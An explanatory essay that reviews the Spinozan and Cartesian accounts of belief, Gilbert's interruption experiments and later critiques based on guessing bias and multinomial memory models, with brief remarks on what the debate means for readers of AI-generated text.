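# Do people automatically believe what they understand, and what follows for AI persuasion

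## What it would mean to believe whatever one understands

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a person can understand a statement without believing it, and since 1990 psychologists have tried to settle the question by experiment. Most people assume that we first understand a claim and then decide whether to believe it. A minority view, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert revived, holds that understanding a claim includes believing it, and that disbelieving it takes a further step.

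Suppose a reader sees on a screen the sentence "Armadillos may be lured from a thicket with soft cheese", which *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) used to introduce the problem. A second later the word "false" appears underneath. The reader knows little about armadillos, trusts the label, and from then on regards the sentence as false. Everyone agrees on that outcome, but not on the second before the label appeared, when the reader had understood the sentence and had nothing yet to judge it by. The dispute is about whether the reader believed the sentence during that second or was undecided.

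### Descartes and Spinoza

René Descartes came to the question by way of theology. If a perfect God gave people their power of judgement, why do they ever get things wrong? The answer that Descartes, in *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), gives is that judging takes two faculties. The understanding only apprehends ideas and neither affirms nor denies them. The will does the affirming and denying, and because it reaches further than the understanding, people affirm things they do not clearly grasp. Error is therefore avoidable, since anyone who holds back assent until matters are clear will not go wrong. This remedy needs a stage at which the idea is in the mind and assent is not. Descartes describes himself at such a stage, unable to tell whether his thinking nature and his bodily nature are the same thing, and indifferent between the two answers. (He did not think the will equally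 free everywhere. When he saw with great clarity that he existed, he "could not but judge" that it was true.)

Baruch Spinoza denied that we have a separate will that can withhold assent. He argued in *Ethics* that having an idea already involves affirming something. To conceive of a triangle, for example, is to affirm that its angles equal two right angles, and neither can occur without the other. He anticipated the objection that people can imagine a winged horse without believing that it exists. He replied that a child who imagines the horse and has nothing else in mind will take it to be there, because nothing in the child's mind counts against it. Other people doubt the horse because they have further ideas that exclude it, or because they notice that their idea of it is inadequate. For Spinoza, suspending judgement is just this noticing rather than an act of free will.

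The modern debate names its two positions after Spinoza and Descartes but simplifies what both men thought, so it is safer to treat the names as labels. Steinberg (2022), in *Spinoza's Dynamic Theory of Mind in the 21st Century*, gives a "highly qualified" yes to the question of whether Spinoza held the theory now named after him. Spinoza explained disbelief as a stronger idea overpowering a weaker one, which is more of an explanation than the modern theory offers. His winged-horse argument also concerns a mind with no other ideas in it, and no adult reader has such a mind. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Thinking is Believing*, a philosopher's defence of the Spinozan view, reports the historian Alan Nelson's reading that Descartes himself thought people believe whatever they think and can at best swamp one belief with another.

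On the Cartesian model, people can understand a statement without accepting it, and they accept or reject it in a single later assessment. On the Spinozan model, people first accept every statement they understand, and must then make an effort to reject it if it turns out to be false. *You Can't Not Believe Everything You Read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) says that Descartes thought people can and should understand statements without believing them, while Spinoza agreed that they should but thought they cannot.

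### What counts as accepting

Comprehending a statement means grasping what it says, while accepting it means representing it as true, so that it can guide memory, inference or action, whether or not one would endorse it on reflection. A reader could accept the armadillo sentence without consciously judging it true. It would be enough if the reader would have used soft cheese to catch an armadillo had the label never appeared.

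Some philosophers use "accept" in nearly the opposite sense. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) takes up a distinction from Cohen, for whom accepting a statement means deliberately adopting it as a working premise without judging it true, as scientists do with Newtonian mechanics. Acceptance in Cohen's sense is voluntary, whereas the kind discussed here is supposed to be involuntary.

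Mandelbaum sets a fairly low standard for belief: perception can cause it, it serves as a premise in inferences, and it combines with desires to produce behaviour. Acceptance meets this standard, though whether a state that meets only this standard should be called belief is disputed. He reserves "endorse" for what a person consciously does with a statement. In *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief*, Peters (2017), who doubts the theory, finds the same distinction between automatic and conscious affirmation in Gilbert's work. A person could therefore accept two contradictory statements without ever asserting the contradiction, because assertion goes with endorsement. And because acceptance need not be conscious, a reader who honestly reports never having believed the armadillo sentence may still have accepted it.

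Cognitive load and fluency are conditions under which people read, not kinds of belief. Cognitive load is a second task that takes attention away from evaluating a statement, such as listening for a tone while reading. Fluency is how easily a person reads or processes a statement. The Spinozan model ties acceptance to understanding, so it applies to clumsy sentences as much as smooth ones, provided the reader finishes and understands them. Smooth prose may well seem truer than clumsy prose, but that would be a separate effect needing its own evidence.

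A reader could also come to believe the armadillo sentence in more ordinary ways. They might hear it from a zoologist and trust zoologists, or the zoologist might give reasons, such as that armadillos find food by smell and soft cheese smells strongly. Trust in a source and persuasion by reasons would both exist on either model. The Spinozan model concerns a more basic acceptance that comes before the reader has weighed the source or heard any reasons.

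### The library comparison

Gilbert and colleagues explain the two models with a library of a few million books, few of them fiction. The librarian wants to tell fiction from nonfiction by glancing at the spine. One sensible system is to put a red tag on every work of fiction and a blue tag on every work of nonfiction. The other is to tag only the fiction.

Tagging only the fiction saves a great deal of work. If one book in twenty were fiction, the librarian would paste one-twentieth as many tags. The drawback is that a new novel has no tag until someone reads it, so until then it counts as nonfiction. In the red-and-blue library, the new novel would also have no tag, but that would only mean that nobody had read it yet.

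In the library analogy, books stand for statements. A book's arrival on the shelf represents comprehension, reading it represents assessment, and tagging it represents recording the verdict in memory. The Cartesian mind uses red and blue tags, while the Spinozan mind tags only what it has found to be false. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, a later paper on memory, lists three possible states for a remembered statement on the Cartesian model: untagged, tagged "true" or tagged "false". The Spinozan model allows only two, because a missing tag already means "true", so it has no way to mark a statement as unchecked.

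Gilbert and colleagues draw on perception to argue that people automatically believe what they understand. A driver who sees a dachshund lying in the road swerves without first asking whether it is real, and an animal that checked everything it perceived before acting would not survive long. If the ability to understand speech developed from the ability to perceive, then hearing "There's a charging rhinoceros!" may work rather like seeing one. The feeling of entertaining an idea without believing it could then be an illusion of introspection.

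The argument makes the Spinozan model a serious possibility, but probably no more than that. One of its examples, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, can also be used against the argument. Someone who has measured the lines still sees them as unequal but would bet that they are equal. One could say that this person repeatedly accepts a falsehood and then rejects it. But one could also say that how things look is separate from what one believes, in which case perception is a poor model for instant belief.

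### Why interruption separates the models

Once a librarian has read and classified *Civilization and Its Discontents*, someone asking about it from outside the library window will hear "nonfiction" in either library. The answer doesn't reveal whether the book has a blue tag or a bare spine. The same is true of people. On the Cartesian model, the armadillo reader goes from undecided to "false", and on the Spinozan model, from "true" to "false". For a true sentence, the reader goes from undecided to "true" on the Cartesian model and stays at "true" on the Spinozan. The end states are the same under both models, so no question put to a person who has finished thinking can tell the models apart.

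So a test has to interrupt the process partway. If someone slips *War of the Worlds* onto the shelves and asks about it again before the librarian has read it, the red-and-blue librarian says to come back tomorrow, while the other says that it is nonfiction. With people, the interruption has to come after the reader has understood the sentence but before they have finished assessing it, because an earlier one leaves little or no comprehension and a later one changes nothing. Researchers usually interrupt the assessment by imposing cognitive load.

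Bongiorno (2021), in *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions*, explains what each model predicts when people are short of mental resources. If accepting and rejecting a statement both result from one effortful process, mental load should hamper them equally and leave the statement neither believed nor disbelieved. If accepting is effortless and only rejecting takes effort, load should block only the rejection.

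| The statement is | Assessment complete (both models) | Interrupted, Cartesian model | Interrupted, Spinozan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Reader holds it true | Reader is undecided | Reader holds it true |
| False | Reader holds it false | Reader is undecided | Reader holds it true |

A Spinozan mind therefore errs in only one direction when interrupted. It takes false statements for true, but it still judges true statements correctly because it believes every statement at first. Gilbert looked for this pattern in his 1990 and 1993 experiments.

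Peters points out that an interruption reveals the mind's prior state only if the interruption did not create that state. Perhaps a reader, when unhurried, stays neutral on a claim about armadillos until they have judged it, but under strain defaults to "true". Such a reader's responses would match the last column of the table whenever a tone interrupted them, but the reader would be Cartesian the rest of the time.

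The middle column raises a more mundane worry. If the experimenter offers only the answers "true" and "false", undecided readers have to pick one. If they tend to pick "true", their answers will look exactly like those of Spinozan readers.

### Three strengths of the claim

Suppose, then, that interrupted people do call false statements true too often. Psychologists call this a truth bias, a tendency to judge or remember statements as true more often than is warranted. The term doesn't specify what causes the tendency, and at least three different claims would explain it.

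The strongest form of the hypothesis, as Gilbert and colleagues state it, is that people always accept a statement when they understand it, and that no context, warning or effort of will can prevent this. Mandelbaum calls it nomologically impossible, meaning contrary to the laws by which human minds work, to entertain a statement without immediately believing it.

The default claim is that people usually accept what they are told, but that knowledge, context or distrust can prevent acceptance from the start. Street and Kingstone (2016), in *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, mention Levine's work as a weaker claim of this kind.

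It is also possible that the reader never accepted the statement, but was undecided and answered "true" because an answer was required. This tendency to answer "true" when one does not remember or know is called guessing bias. Such answers are better evidence of how people respond to questions than of what they believe.

One natural way to test the strong claim is to warn readers in advance. Suppose an experimenter shows the word "false" before the armadillo sentence and then interrupts the reader. If the strong claim is right, the warning won't help, and the reader will still tend to believe the sentence. If believing is only a default, people should be able to change it. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a person listening to a propagandist might adopt a "skeptic's set", marking everything as false at first and then correcting the mark on the occasional truth, much as a library made up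 mostly of fiction would do better to tag its nonfiction. Interrupting such a person should produce the opposite error, making them mistake truths for falsehoods. Gilbert and colleagues concede that if people can do this, the strongest form of their hypothesis is wrong.

However, a reversal of that kind would not show that people accept anything by default, because guesses also depend on context. Street and Kingstone favour an account they call "informed Cartesian", in which undecided people guess from what they know of the situation. Someone who thinks most speakers are honest will guess "true", and an interrogator who expects lies will guess "lie". To separate guessing from acceptance, researchers have to let people say they are unsure, and Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, criticise earlier studies for withholding that option. Readers who were only guessing should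 take it, while those who had accepted the statement would seem to have no reason to.

That test is good but not conclusive. Mandelbaum treats belief as a matter of degree, and a person who believes something weakly might well prefer "unsure" to "true". Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring whether the statement affects some other decision, without asking whether it is true. Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone had people sentence a criminal defendant after reading false information about him. A habit of ticking "true" should not add years to a prison term, although an undecided reader might give some weight to a statement just in case. No single measure is enough. The strong claim is by far the easiest of the three to refute, since one clear case of someone understanding a statement without accepting it would be sufficient.

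The answer matters for AI systems because they produce many fluent statements and people often read online under time pressure. Under that pressure, readers may get no further than automatic acceptance, according to *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. If the strong claim is right, a notice that the output may contain errors cannot keep readers from accepting the errors at first, and they can reject them only afterwards, with time and attention. If people merely accept by default, what they know and expect before reading can help keep them from accepting the errors at all.

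## Gilbert's interruption experiments

Interrupting people between understanding a statement and judging it requires statements they can understand but cannot check against what they know, so Gilbert and colleagues used an invented vocabulary. In 1990 they told 35 female students at the University of Texas that they would be learning words the way a traveller picks them up abroad. A computer showed each student 28 sentences, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", that paired a nonsense noun, presented as Hopi, with an English meaning. Each sentence stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause of two or ten seconds, the word "true" or "false" appeared for three seconds, except on some trials, which had no label.

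Sometimes a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the label came up, and the student had to press a button as fast as she could. This drew her attention away from the label just as she was taking it in, though the experimenter described it as a measure of her general response speed. At the end the computer asked about 12 of the sentences ("Is a twyrin a doctor?"), mixed with nine questions about sentences that had never appeared. The students could answer "true", "false", "no information" or "never seen".

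The tone hardly affected how well students identified true sentences. They got 55% right without it and 58% with it. For false sentences, correct answers fell from 55% without the tone to 35% with it. The table shows how students classified the sentences, with the last column calculated by subtraction.

| Sentence | Answered "true" | Answered "false" | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, no tone | 55% | 22% | 23% |
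| True, tone | 58% | 17% | 25% |
| False, no tone | 21% | 55% | 24% |
| False, tone | 33% | 35% | 32% |

When students were interrupted, their correct answers about false sentences fell by 20 percentage points. Only 12 of those points came from students calling more of the false sentences true. The other eight went to the remaining answers, mostly "no information", which is what an undecided reader should say. Even after the tone, students called false sentences false about as often as they called them true. But if the tone had simply left students undecided, they should also have answered "no information" more often for true sentences, and they barely did.

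### From the asymmetry to the model

It takes several steps to get from these percentages to a conclusion about belief:

1. When the tone sounds, the student has already understood the sentence.
2. The tone disrupts her assessment of the sentence and nothing else that matters to her later answer.
3. Where the assessment fails, whatever state comprehension produced stays in memory, and she answers from that state.
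4. If that state is neutral, interruption should do as much harm to true sentences as to false ones. If it is acceptance, interruption should harm only the false ones.
5. Interruption harmed only the false ones.

It follows that comprehension produces acceptance.

It seems safe to assume the students understood the sentences. They had eight seconds to read about six simple words and at least two more seconds before the label, and the length of the pause made no difference to the results. But this means the tone came ten seconds or more after a student first took in the sentence. A Spinozan can reply that the student had nothing to judge a nonsense sentence by, so her initial belief would have survived the wait. That seems right, but the delay still makes the experiment a less direct test of what happens at the moment of comprehension than it first appears.

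The assumption of equal harm is shakier. After a "true" label, the student can keep the sentence as it stands, but after a "false" label she must store its negation, which may be more work. Consistent with this, Gilbert and colleagues report that students took 577 milliseconds to respond to the tone after a "false" label and 537 after a "true" one. They also cite decades of research in which people verified true affirmative sentences faster than false ones. The psycholinguists Clark and Chase explained that finding with a mental "truth index" that starts at true and changes only when a sentence turns out to be false, and Gilbert and colleagues interpret this account as Spinozan. But a student who stayed undecided until the label appeared might also need longer to record "false" than "true". The tone would then interfere more with her processing of false sentences even if she had never accepted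 any of them.

### Forgetting and guessing

Gilbert and colleagues also had evidence against another possible explanation, that the tone kept the false sentences out of memory and students said "true" to whatever they didn't recognise. Students mistook 9% of interrupted sentences for ones they had never seen, against 8% of uninterrupted ones, so the tone did not make them forget having read a sentence. When they wrongly claimed to know a foil, they called it false more often than true (8% of foils against 3%).

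Gilbert and colleagues took more seriously the possibility that students remembered the sentence, were unsure of its label, and guessed "true". They reasoned that unsure people hesitate, so they compared response times, which they trusted more than people's own reports of confidence. Students were, if anything, quicker after an interruption, taking 4.2 seconds on average to classify interrupted sentences and 4.9 seconds for uninterrupted ones. When they wrongly called a false sentence true, they took 3.4 seconds if the tone had interrupted it and 4.0 seconds if it had not.

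This is good evidence against the idea that students forgot the sentences entirely, but weaker evidence against guessing. People may guess differently about a sentence they remember than about one they have never seen, and a habitual guess can be fast.

The results also rest on very few answers. After Gilbert and colleagues dropped two students who had missed a tone, 33 remained, and each had seen only two interrupted false sentences. The rise from 21% to 33% in false sentences called true therefore comes to about eight of 66 answers. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if interruption had no real effect, was .028 for the asymmetry in correct answers. For the rise in false sentences called true it was .067, just above the conventional .05 cutoff for significance. The weaker evidence for this rise matters because it is the model's most distinctive prediction. The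 slower response to the tone after "false" was also borderline, at .058.

### Warning people in advance

The Hopi experiment could not separate the strong claim from the default claim, because the students learned that a sentence was false only after reading it. Gilbert and colleagues therefore ran a study in which the true-or-false label sometimes came first. They also replaced sentences with smiles, which they treated as a wordless way of asserting "I am happy".

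Twenty women watched video clips of 16 smiling men. The experimenters said they had put half of the men in a happy mood and half in a sad one before asking them all to smile. Before or after each three-second clip, the word "true" or "false" appeared for two seconds to indicate whether the man's happiness was real. On four trials a high or low tone followed, and the women had to press the matching button. Afterwards, each woman saw eight of the faces again and judged whether each man's happiness was true or false.

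The tone again affected true and false items differently. Correct answers fell from 65% to 35% for insincere faces but went from 60% to 65% for sincere ones. Viewers did no better when the label came before the face. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that people may be unable to start by assuming that something is false, even when they know that a falsehood is coming.

The experiment was too small to establish that warnings don't help. After exclusions for equipment failure and one viewer's suspicion of the cover story, 18 women remained, and each saw only one interrupted face that the experimenters had labelled false in advance. The finding therefore depends on 18 answers, and changing one would move the percentage by more than five points. A warning could have helped quite a bit without showing up in the results.

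The warnings also put viewers in a different position from the sceptical listener Gilbert and colleagues imagined. Someone listening to a propagandist can expect falsehoods throughout, but these viewers expected half the smiles to be sincere and would have had to switch between trust and distrust every few seconds. A failure to do that doesn't show that people cannot stay suspicious of a single source.

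Guessing is harder to exclude here too, because the test lacked foils and a "no information" button. To check whether viewers who had forgotten a label judged the smile by its looks, Gilbert and colleagues had two people who did not know the labels rate the smiles from 1 (very insincere) to 9 (very sincere). The average was 4.9, so the smiles did not look strikingly sincere. This makes guessing from appearance less likely, though viewers could still have had a general habit of answering "true".

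### Reading without judging

If people accept whatever they understand, then just reading a false sentence should make them more likely to believe it, even with no tone to distract them. Gilbert and colleagues tested this with 30 students and an imaginary animal, the glark. The students first learned 20 facts about glarks, seeing each one three times. They then saw new sentences, some true to what they had learned ("Glarks have white fur") and some false ("Glarks have brown fur"). Before each sentence, the researchers told them either to judge whether it was true or just to speed-read it. A fake eye-tracking device encouraged them to actually read the sentences they were told to speed-read.

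Each sentence appeared twice, about ten seconds apart. Students correctly rejected 83.1% of false sentences they had not seen before, but only 75.5% of those they had speed-read moments earlier. For true sentences, speed-reading raised correct answers from 91.6% to 95.9%. In both cases, speed-reading a sentence made students more likely to call it true.

The students seem to have followed the instruction to read without judging. They spent 1.3 seconds on a speed-reading trial and 1.9 seconds on a judging trial. They were slower to judge false sentences than true ones but speed-read both at about the same pace, which suggests that they were not checking whether the sentences were true as they speed-read.

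This experiment has an advantage over the other two. Nobody interrupted the students, so a tone cannot have created the leaning towards "true", although the instruction to hurry may have strained them somewhat. The students also knew enough to reject the false sentences, so the effect was modest, and they still rejected three-quarters of the false sentences they had speed-read. On the Spinozan explanation, speed-reading a sentence created a record of it as true, which competed with what the student had learned and occasionally overrode it.

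A simpler explanation is that the sentence felt familiar the second time and students took familiarity as a sign of truth. Gilbert and colleagues noticed the resemblance to earlier findings on repeated statements and argued that mere exposure could not be responsible, because students who had *judged* a false sentence the first time did better the second time. But those students had answered ten seconds earlier and could simply repeat their answer. Students who had only speed-read the sentence had no earlier answer to repeat, so familiarity could still have misled them.

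Gilbert and colleagues thought that the difficulty of entertaining an idea without believing it might also explain why people who are asked to test a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that would confirm it. This tendency makes more sense if they already half believe the hypothesis. Swann and Giuliano had found that merely entertaining a belief made confirming evidence seem more informative, and Lord, Lepper and Preston had found that asking people to consider the opposite was an effective remedy. These findings fit the Spinozan model but don't require it, because people may use a hypothesis to decide what to look for without believing it.

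### False evidence and prison terms

In all three studies, participants judged whether something was true. In the experiments in *You can't not believe everything you read*, published three years later, participants made a decision instead. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), who obtained the materials for the first experiment from Gilbert, describe it in *The Power of the Truth Bias*. Thirty-five participants played a trial judge and read two crime reports, with true statements in black and false ones in red. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other milder. Half the participants had to search for a digit while they read the false statements.

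Participants read the reports aloud as the text crawled across a video monitor. Strings of digits crawled past too. The distracted participants had to watch for a 5, while the others could ignore the digits. Everyone then recommended a prison term of 0 to 20 years. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, gives the recommended terms in *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, a blog post about Gilbert's work.

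| Average term, in years | False statements made the crime worse | False statements made it milder | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for digits | 11.15 | 5.83 | 5.32 |
| Not searching | 7.03 | 6.03 | 1.00 |

Participants who could concentrate largely disregarded the red text. For those searching for digits, false statements nearly doubled the sentence.

An effect on sentencing is stronger evidence of belief than an effect on memory, because a habit of answering "true" should not lengthen the prison terms participants recommend. A false statement can do that only if participants use it when deciding what the criminal deserves. But memory errors could still explain the effect. A distracted participant might remember a brutal detail, forget that it had appeared in the red text that marked it as false, and use it in good faith, even if they had not believed it while reading.

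The distraction added about four years to the prison sentence when the false statements made the crime worse, but took off only about two months when they made it milder. The Spinozan model doesn't predict this imbalance. It may have arisen because a six-year sentence on a 20-year scale has more room to rise than to fall, or because lurid details anger people whether or not they believe them.

Participants in this experiment also took a memory test, and the distracted ones misremembered more false statements as true but remembered true statements as well as the others did. This resembles the Hopi result but is much weaker evidence because, as Pantazi and her co-authors point out, the digit search ran only during the false statements. The experiment therefore could not show that distraction leaves memory for true statements intact.

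*You can't not believe everything you read* reports two further experiments. One again gave people false information about a criminal defendant, with some of them under cognitive load. The other used time pressure instead of a second task. People read false information about a college student, and those who had to hurry relied on it more when they judged how much they liked the student. Together with the sentencing results, this suggests that the effect does not depend on one kind of distraction or one kind of decision. The time-pressure result does not show whether haste preserves a belief people already had or makes them more willing to believe.

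Pantazi and her co-authors later directly tested the role of distraction. In their first experiment, 74 French-speaking students listened to crime reports in which one speaker gave only true information and another only false. Half of the students also had to count forms of the verb *avoir* during both true and false statements. The false statements swayed undistracted students' judgements of the criminals just as much as distracted students' (a gap of 0.57 standard deviations, against 0.48 for the distracted). In a second experiment, which used written reports and followed Gilbert's procedure closely, false statements again had an influence that did not depend on distraction.

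These results support part of Gilbert's claim, since people used information they knew came from an unreliable source. But the results also undermine the inference from interruption, because if distraction makes no difference, comparing distracted with undistracted people cannot show what the mind does before it finishes assessing a statement. A Spinozan could reply that the undistracted students also failed to reject what they had accepted, perhaps because a continuous story left them no time. That may be true, but the original argument relied on undistracted people managing to reject it. The large effect that Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone found with 35 people may also have been partly luck, as large effects in small samples often are. Harvard University's *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)*, a list of Gilbert's publications, offers the sentencing materials for download, so other researchers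 can check the result.

It is also unclear how far the 1990 results extend beyond the laboratory. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) observe in *You don't have to believe* that most of the evidence for the model comes from made-up facts, about which people have no prior knowledge.

### How the result spread

Gilbert presented the theory to a broad audience of psychologists in *How Mental Systems Believe*, a 1991 article in *American Psychologist*. Teachers still use the experiments to explain why people fall for fake news. Le Moyne College's 2024 course notes, *Do You Believe Everything You Read or Watch on Media?*, present the experiments as proof that Spinoza was right and mention none of the later work against them.

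Yudkowsky's post of 10 October 2007 brought the result to readers interested in rationality and AI. It gives the percentages from the Hopi study and the prison terms, but not the sample sizes or the borderline p-values. Yudkowsky concluded that people should be more careful around unreliable information, especially while doing something else. One reader concluded that it would be best to block all advertisements. Another, Hugo Mercier, linked to a paper by Hasson and colleagues that he thought rightly claimed to refute the strongest of Gilbert's ideas.

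## Guessing and memory as rival explanations

Suppose the computer had labelled "A twyrin is a doctor" false, and a student later pressed "false" when it asked her about twyrins. She may have remembered the label, remembered only the sentence and guessed the label, or not recognised the sentence and guessed anyway. All three count as correct answers in Gilbert's percentages. The Spinozan argument requires that distraction stop people from marking falsehoods as false, but distraction could change the percentages without doing that.

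People who lean towards "true" when they guess will be right about most of the true sentences whose labels they have forgotten, and wrong about most of the false ones. The more labels they forget, the wider the gap between their scores on true and false sentences. If they guessed "true" and "false" equally often, lucky guesses would raise both scores by the same amount. So forgetting alone can make it look as though people have a special difficulty with falsehoods.

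### A model that separates memory from guessing

Psychologists address this problem with a multinomial model, which uses the pattern of people's answers to estimate memory and guessing separately. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* adapts a model that Riefer, Hu and Batchelder published in 1994 for studying how people remember where information came from. The adapted model suits a test in which people say whether a statement is old or new and, if they think it is old, which label it had. Its simplest form has five probabilities.

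| Symbol | Probability that a person ... |
|---|---|
| D | recognises a statement from the study phase |
| d | remembers the label of a statement they recognise |
| a | guesses "true" for a statement they recognise but whose label they have forgotten |
| b | guesses that a statement they do not recognise is old |
| g | guesses "true" for a statement they have only guessed is old |

A person can reach the right answer by several routes. The probability of each route is the product of its steps, and the total is the sum of the routes. For a true statement:

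P(answers "true") = D·d + D·(1 − d)·a + (1 − D)·b·g

Reading from left to right, the person remembers the statement and its label, or remembers the statement and guesses the label, or doesn't recognise the statement, guesses that it is old and then guesses its label. For a false statement, the guesses have to go the other way:

P(answers "false") = D·d + D·(1 − d)·(1 − a) + (1 − D)·b·(1 − g)

D and d can differ between true and false statements, but the guessing rates must be the same for both, because someone who has forgotten a statement's label can't base their guess on it.

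Researchers can't observe d directly, so they look for the set of values that makes people's answers most probable. They then force two values to be equal, such as d for true statements and d for false ones, and check whether the model fits noticeably worse. If it doesn't, the data give no reason to think that people remember one label better than the other.

True and false statements alone do not provide enough information to separate guessing from memory. They give only two percentages for recognised statements, but there are three numbers to work out, d for each label and a. Adding statements with no label, or with the label "uncertain", solves this because people sometimes forget that such a statement had no verdict, and their errors then show which way they guess. Gilbert's students saw some sentences without labels, but Gilbert and colleagues left those out of the final test.

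### Equal memory, unequal scores

An example with invented numbers shows how much guessing can distort the scores. It includes only statements that people recognise, so D, b and g drop out. Undistracted people remember half the labels and guess "true" 70% of the time when they forget. They get .5 + .5 × .7 = 85% of the true statements right, and .5 + .5 × .3 = 65% of the false ones. Distracted people remember 30% of the labels and guess "true" 80% of the time when they forget. They get .3 + .7 × .8 = 86% of the true statements right, and .3 + .7 × .2 = 44% of the false ones.

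| | Labels remembered (d) | "True" guesses (a) | True statements correct | False statements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undistracted | .5 | .7 | 85% | 65% |
| Distracted | .3 | .8 | 86% | 44% |

In this example, people always remember "true" and "false" labels equally well, and distraction harms memory for both by the same amount. Yet distraction seems to have lowered accuracy only on the false statements, by 21 points, which is the pattern Gilbert found.

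Much of the asymmetry would appear even if distraction had no effect on guessing. If the distracted people had still guessed "true" 70% of the time, they would have scored 79% on true statements and 51% on false ones, which are falls of 6 and 14 points. The shift in guessing is needed only to explain why the score for true statements didn't fall.

Gilbert's Hopi percentages fit an account based on memory and guessing. Suppose that without the tone, whichever label a sentence had, the students remembered both sentence and label 33.5% of the time and guessed a label another 43% of the time, with guesses split about evenly between "true" and "false". Suppose that with the tone they remembered both 21.5% of the time and guessed another 50% of the time, favouring "true" by about 70 to 30. The expected percentages of "true" and "false" answers then all come within two points of the real ones. The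 Spinozan model can also explain these results, so the percentages can't show which account is right.

A Spinozan could reply that the model just gives acceptance another name. If a student has lost the "false" label and calls the sentence true because it is unmarked in her memory, the model counts her answer as a guess. The objection is correct, and estimating a cannot show why people lean towards "true". But the Spinozan model also makes predictions about d. If the mind marks only falsehoods, a statement with a "true" label should leave the same trace as a statement with no label, and people should have trouble telling the two apart later. Distraction should not harm memory for "true" labels, since there would be nothing to store. People should also take unmarked statements for true even where most statements are false.

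### Why unseen foils do not settle it

Gilbert and colleagues considered whether students tended to answer "true" when guessing. Their main evidence against this was that students who wrongly claimed to know a foil they hadn't seen called it false more often than true. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it consists of only about 24 "false" answers and 9 "true" ones.

More importantly, foils measure g, whereas the objection is about a, and the two kinds of guess may be biased in different directions. *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* (Nadarevic and Erdfelder, 2025) notes that people typically judge statements they think are old to be truer than statements they think are new. Pantazi and colleagues found that the same people called new statements false more often than true but mistook old false statements for true. They suggest that the new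 statements seemed less true because they were less familiar.

The difference between guesses about recognised and unrecognised statements seems to vary across experiments. In *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, the model fitted significantly worse when the researchers forced the two kinds of guess to be equal, but it fitted well under the same constraint in two earlier experiments of the same type.

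The objection claims that an interruption makes people more inclined to guess "true" about the interrupted sentence. Guesses about foils could not test this even if the two kinds of guess were identical, because the tone sounded only during some of the sentences the students studied, and they never studied the foils.

### Letting people say they are unsure

A more direct way to find out whether people are guessing is to let them say they don't know. The Hopi test seems to have had a "no information" button, but the instructions reserved it for sentences that had come without a label. Students who knew that a label had appeared but had forgotten which one could not honestly press it. Viewers in the smile study could answer only "true" or "false".

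Street and Richardson tested whether letting people say they are undecided changes their early judgements. People pressed a button as soon as a stimulus began and kept updating their answer as they changed their minds. With only two buttons, they leaned towards "true" in the first moments, as the Spinozan model predicts. When they could also report that they were undecided, the early lean disappeared.

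That experiment had no second task, so a Spinozan could say that people had enough spare attention to start evaluating at once. Street and Kingstone therefore adapted Gilbert's smile study and kept its tone as a second task. They showed 82 Canadian undergraduates silent eight-second clips of speakers who were either lying or telling the truth about people they had met on holiday. The word "Lie" or "Truth" followed each clip. On eight of the 20 trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second after the word appeared, and the viewer had to press the spacebar. At the test, viewers saw a still image of each speaker and had to recall the label. One group could answer only "lie" or "truth", and the other could also answer "unsure".

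Viewers who had to choose between "truth" and "lie" answered "truth" for 56% of the interrupted speakers and 47% of the others. When viewers could also answer "unsure", the figures were 51% and 48%, and the difference was not significant. These percentages exclude the "unsure" answers, so 50% means no lean either way. The extra option reduced the number of "truth" answers but not the number of "lie" answers, as one would expect if some of the "truth" answers had been guesses.

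The two-option group closely replicated the design of the smile study, except that the label always came after the clip and the speakers were talking rather than smiling. Street and Kingstone reproduced Gilbert's result in this group, and the effect disappeared when they added an "unsure" button, which is more informative than simply failing to find it. Still, the effect was only nine points, and viewers used "unsure" for just 10% of their answers. Designers of forms for reviewing AI output also have to decide whether to include an "unsure" button.

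A Spinozan could also say that people unconsciously believe the speaker, whichever button they press. Street and Kingstone reply that Gilbert's evidence also consists of button presses, so if these cannot reveal what people believe, the original experiments do not support the Spinozan model either. Their reply seems right about the Hopi and smile studies, but it is weaker against the sentencing experiment.

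### Measuring memory for the labels

In *Spinoza's error*, Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2013) used a multinomial model to test whether people store both truth and falsity in memory. Participants studied trivia statements from three sources, one giving only true statements, one only false statements, and one equal numbers of each. The researchers told half of the participants in advance how reliable each source was. These participants were later better than the others at remembering which source had given a statement, but only for the all-true and all-false sources. They remembered truth and falsity equally well, and the same was true after a week in a second experiment.

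Under the Spinozan model, knowing that a source is always right should not have helped, because only false statements need a mark. But participants in these experiments had no second task, so the experiments test how people store truth and falsity, not what happens when people are interrupted.

In 2019 the same two researchers added the interruption, with the same timing Gilbert had used. In the first experiment, 65 participants studied trivia for an imaginary quiz show, and each statement was followed by the label "true", "false" or "uncertain". About half of the participants also had to press a key to show whether a picture beside the label was of a woman or a boy. As the Cartesian model predicts, this distraction reduced memory for both the "true" and "false" labels, in the raw percentages as well as in the statistical model's estimates.

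The second experiment tested 86 participants on German translations of Gilbert's own Hopi sentences and similar ones. In the plain percentages, distraction reduced correct answers for false sentences but not for true ones, much as in 1990. The multinomial model gave nearly the opposite result. According to the summary of the follow-up in *Processing of veracity cues* (Antes, Schwan and Huff, 2025), distraction impaired memory for both labels with trivia, but only for the label "true" with nonsense sentences. Distracted participants also guessed "true" more often in both experiments, which is the shift that the invented example relied on.

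This is probably the most damaging result for the original argument, because the study used nearly the original materials and its data show both the misleading pattern and its likely source. But the result should not carry too much weight on its own. The researchers had not predicted that distraction would harm only memory for "true", and the asymmetry in the raw percentages was weak, since the overall test for it was not significant.

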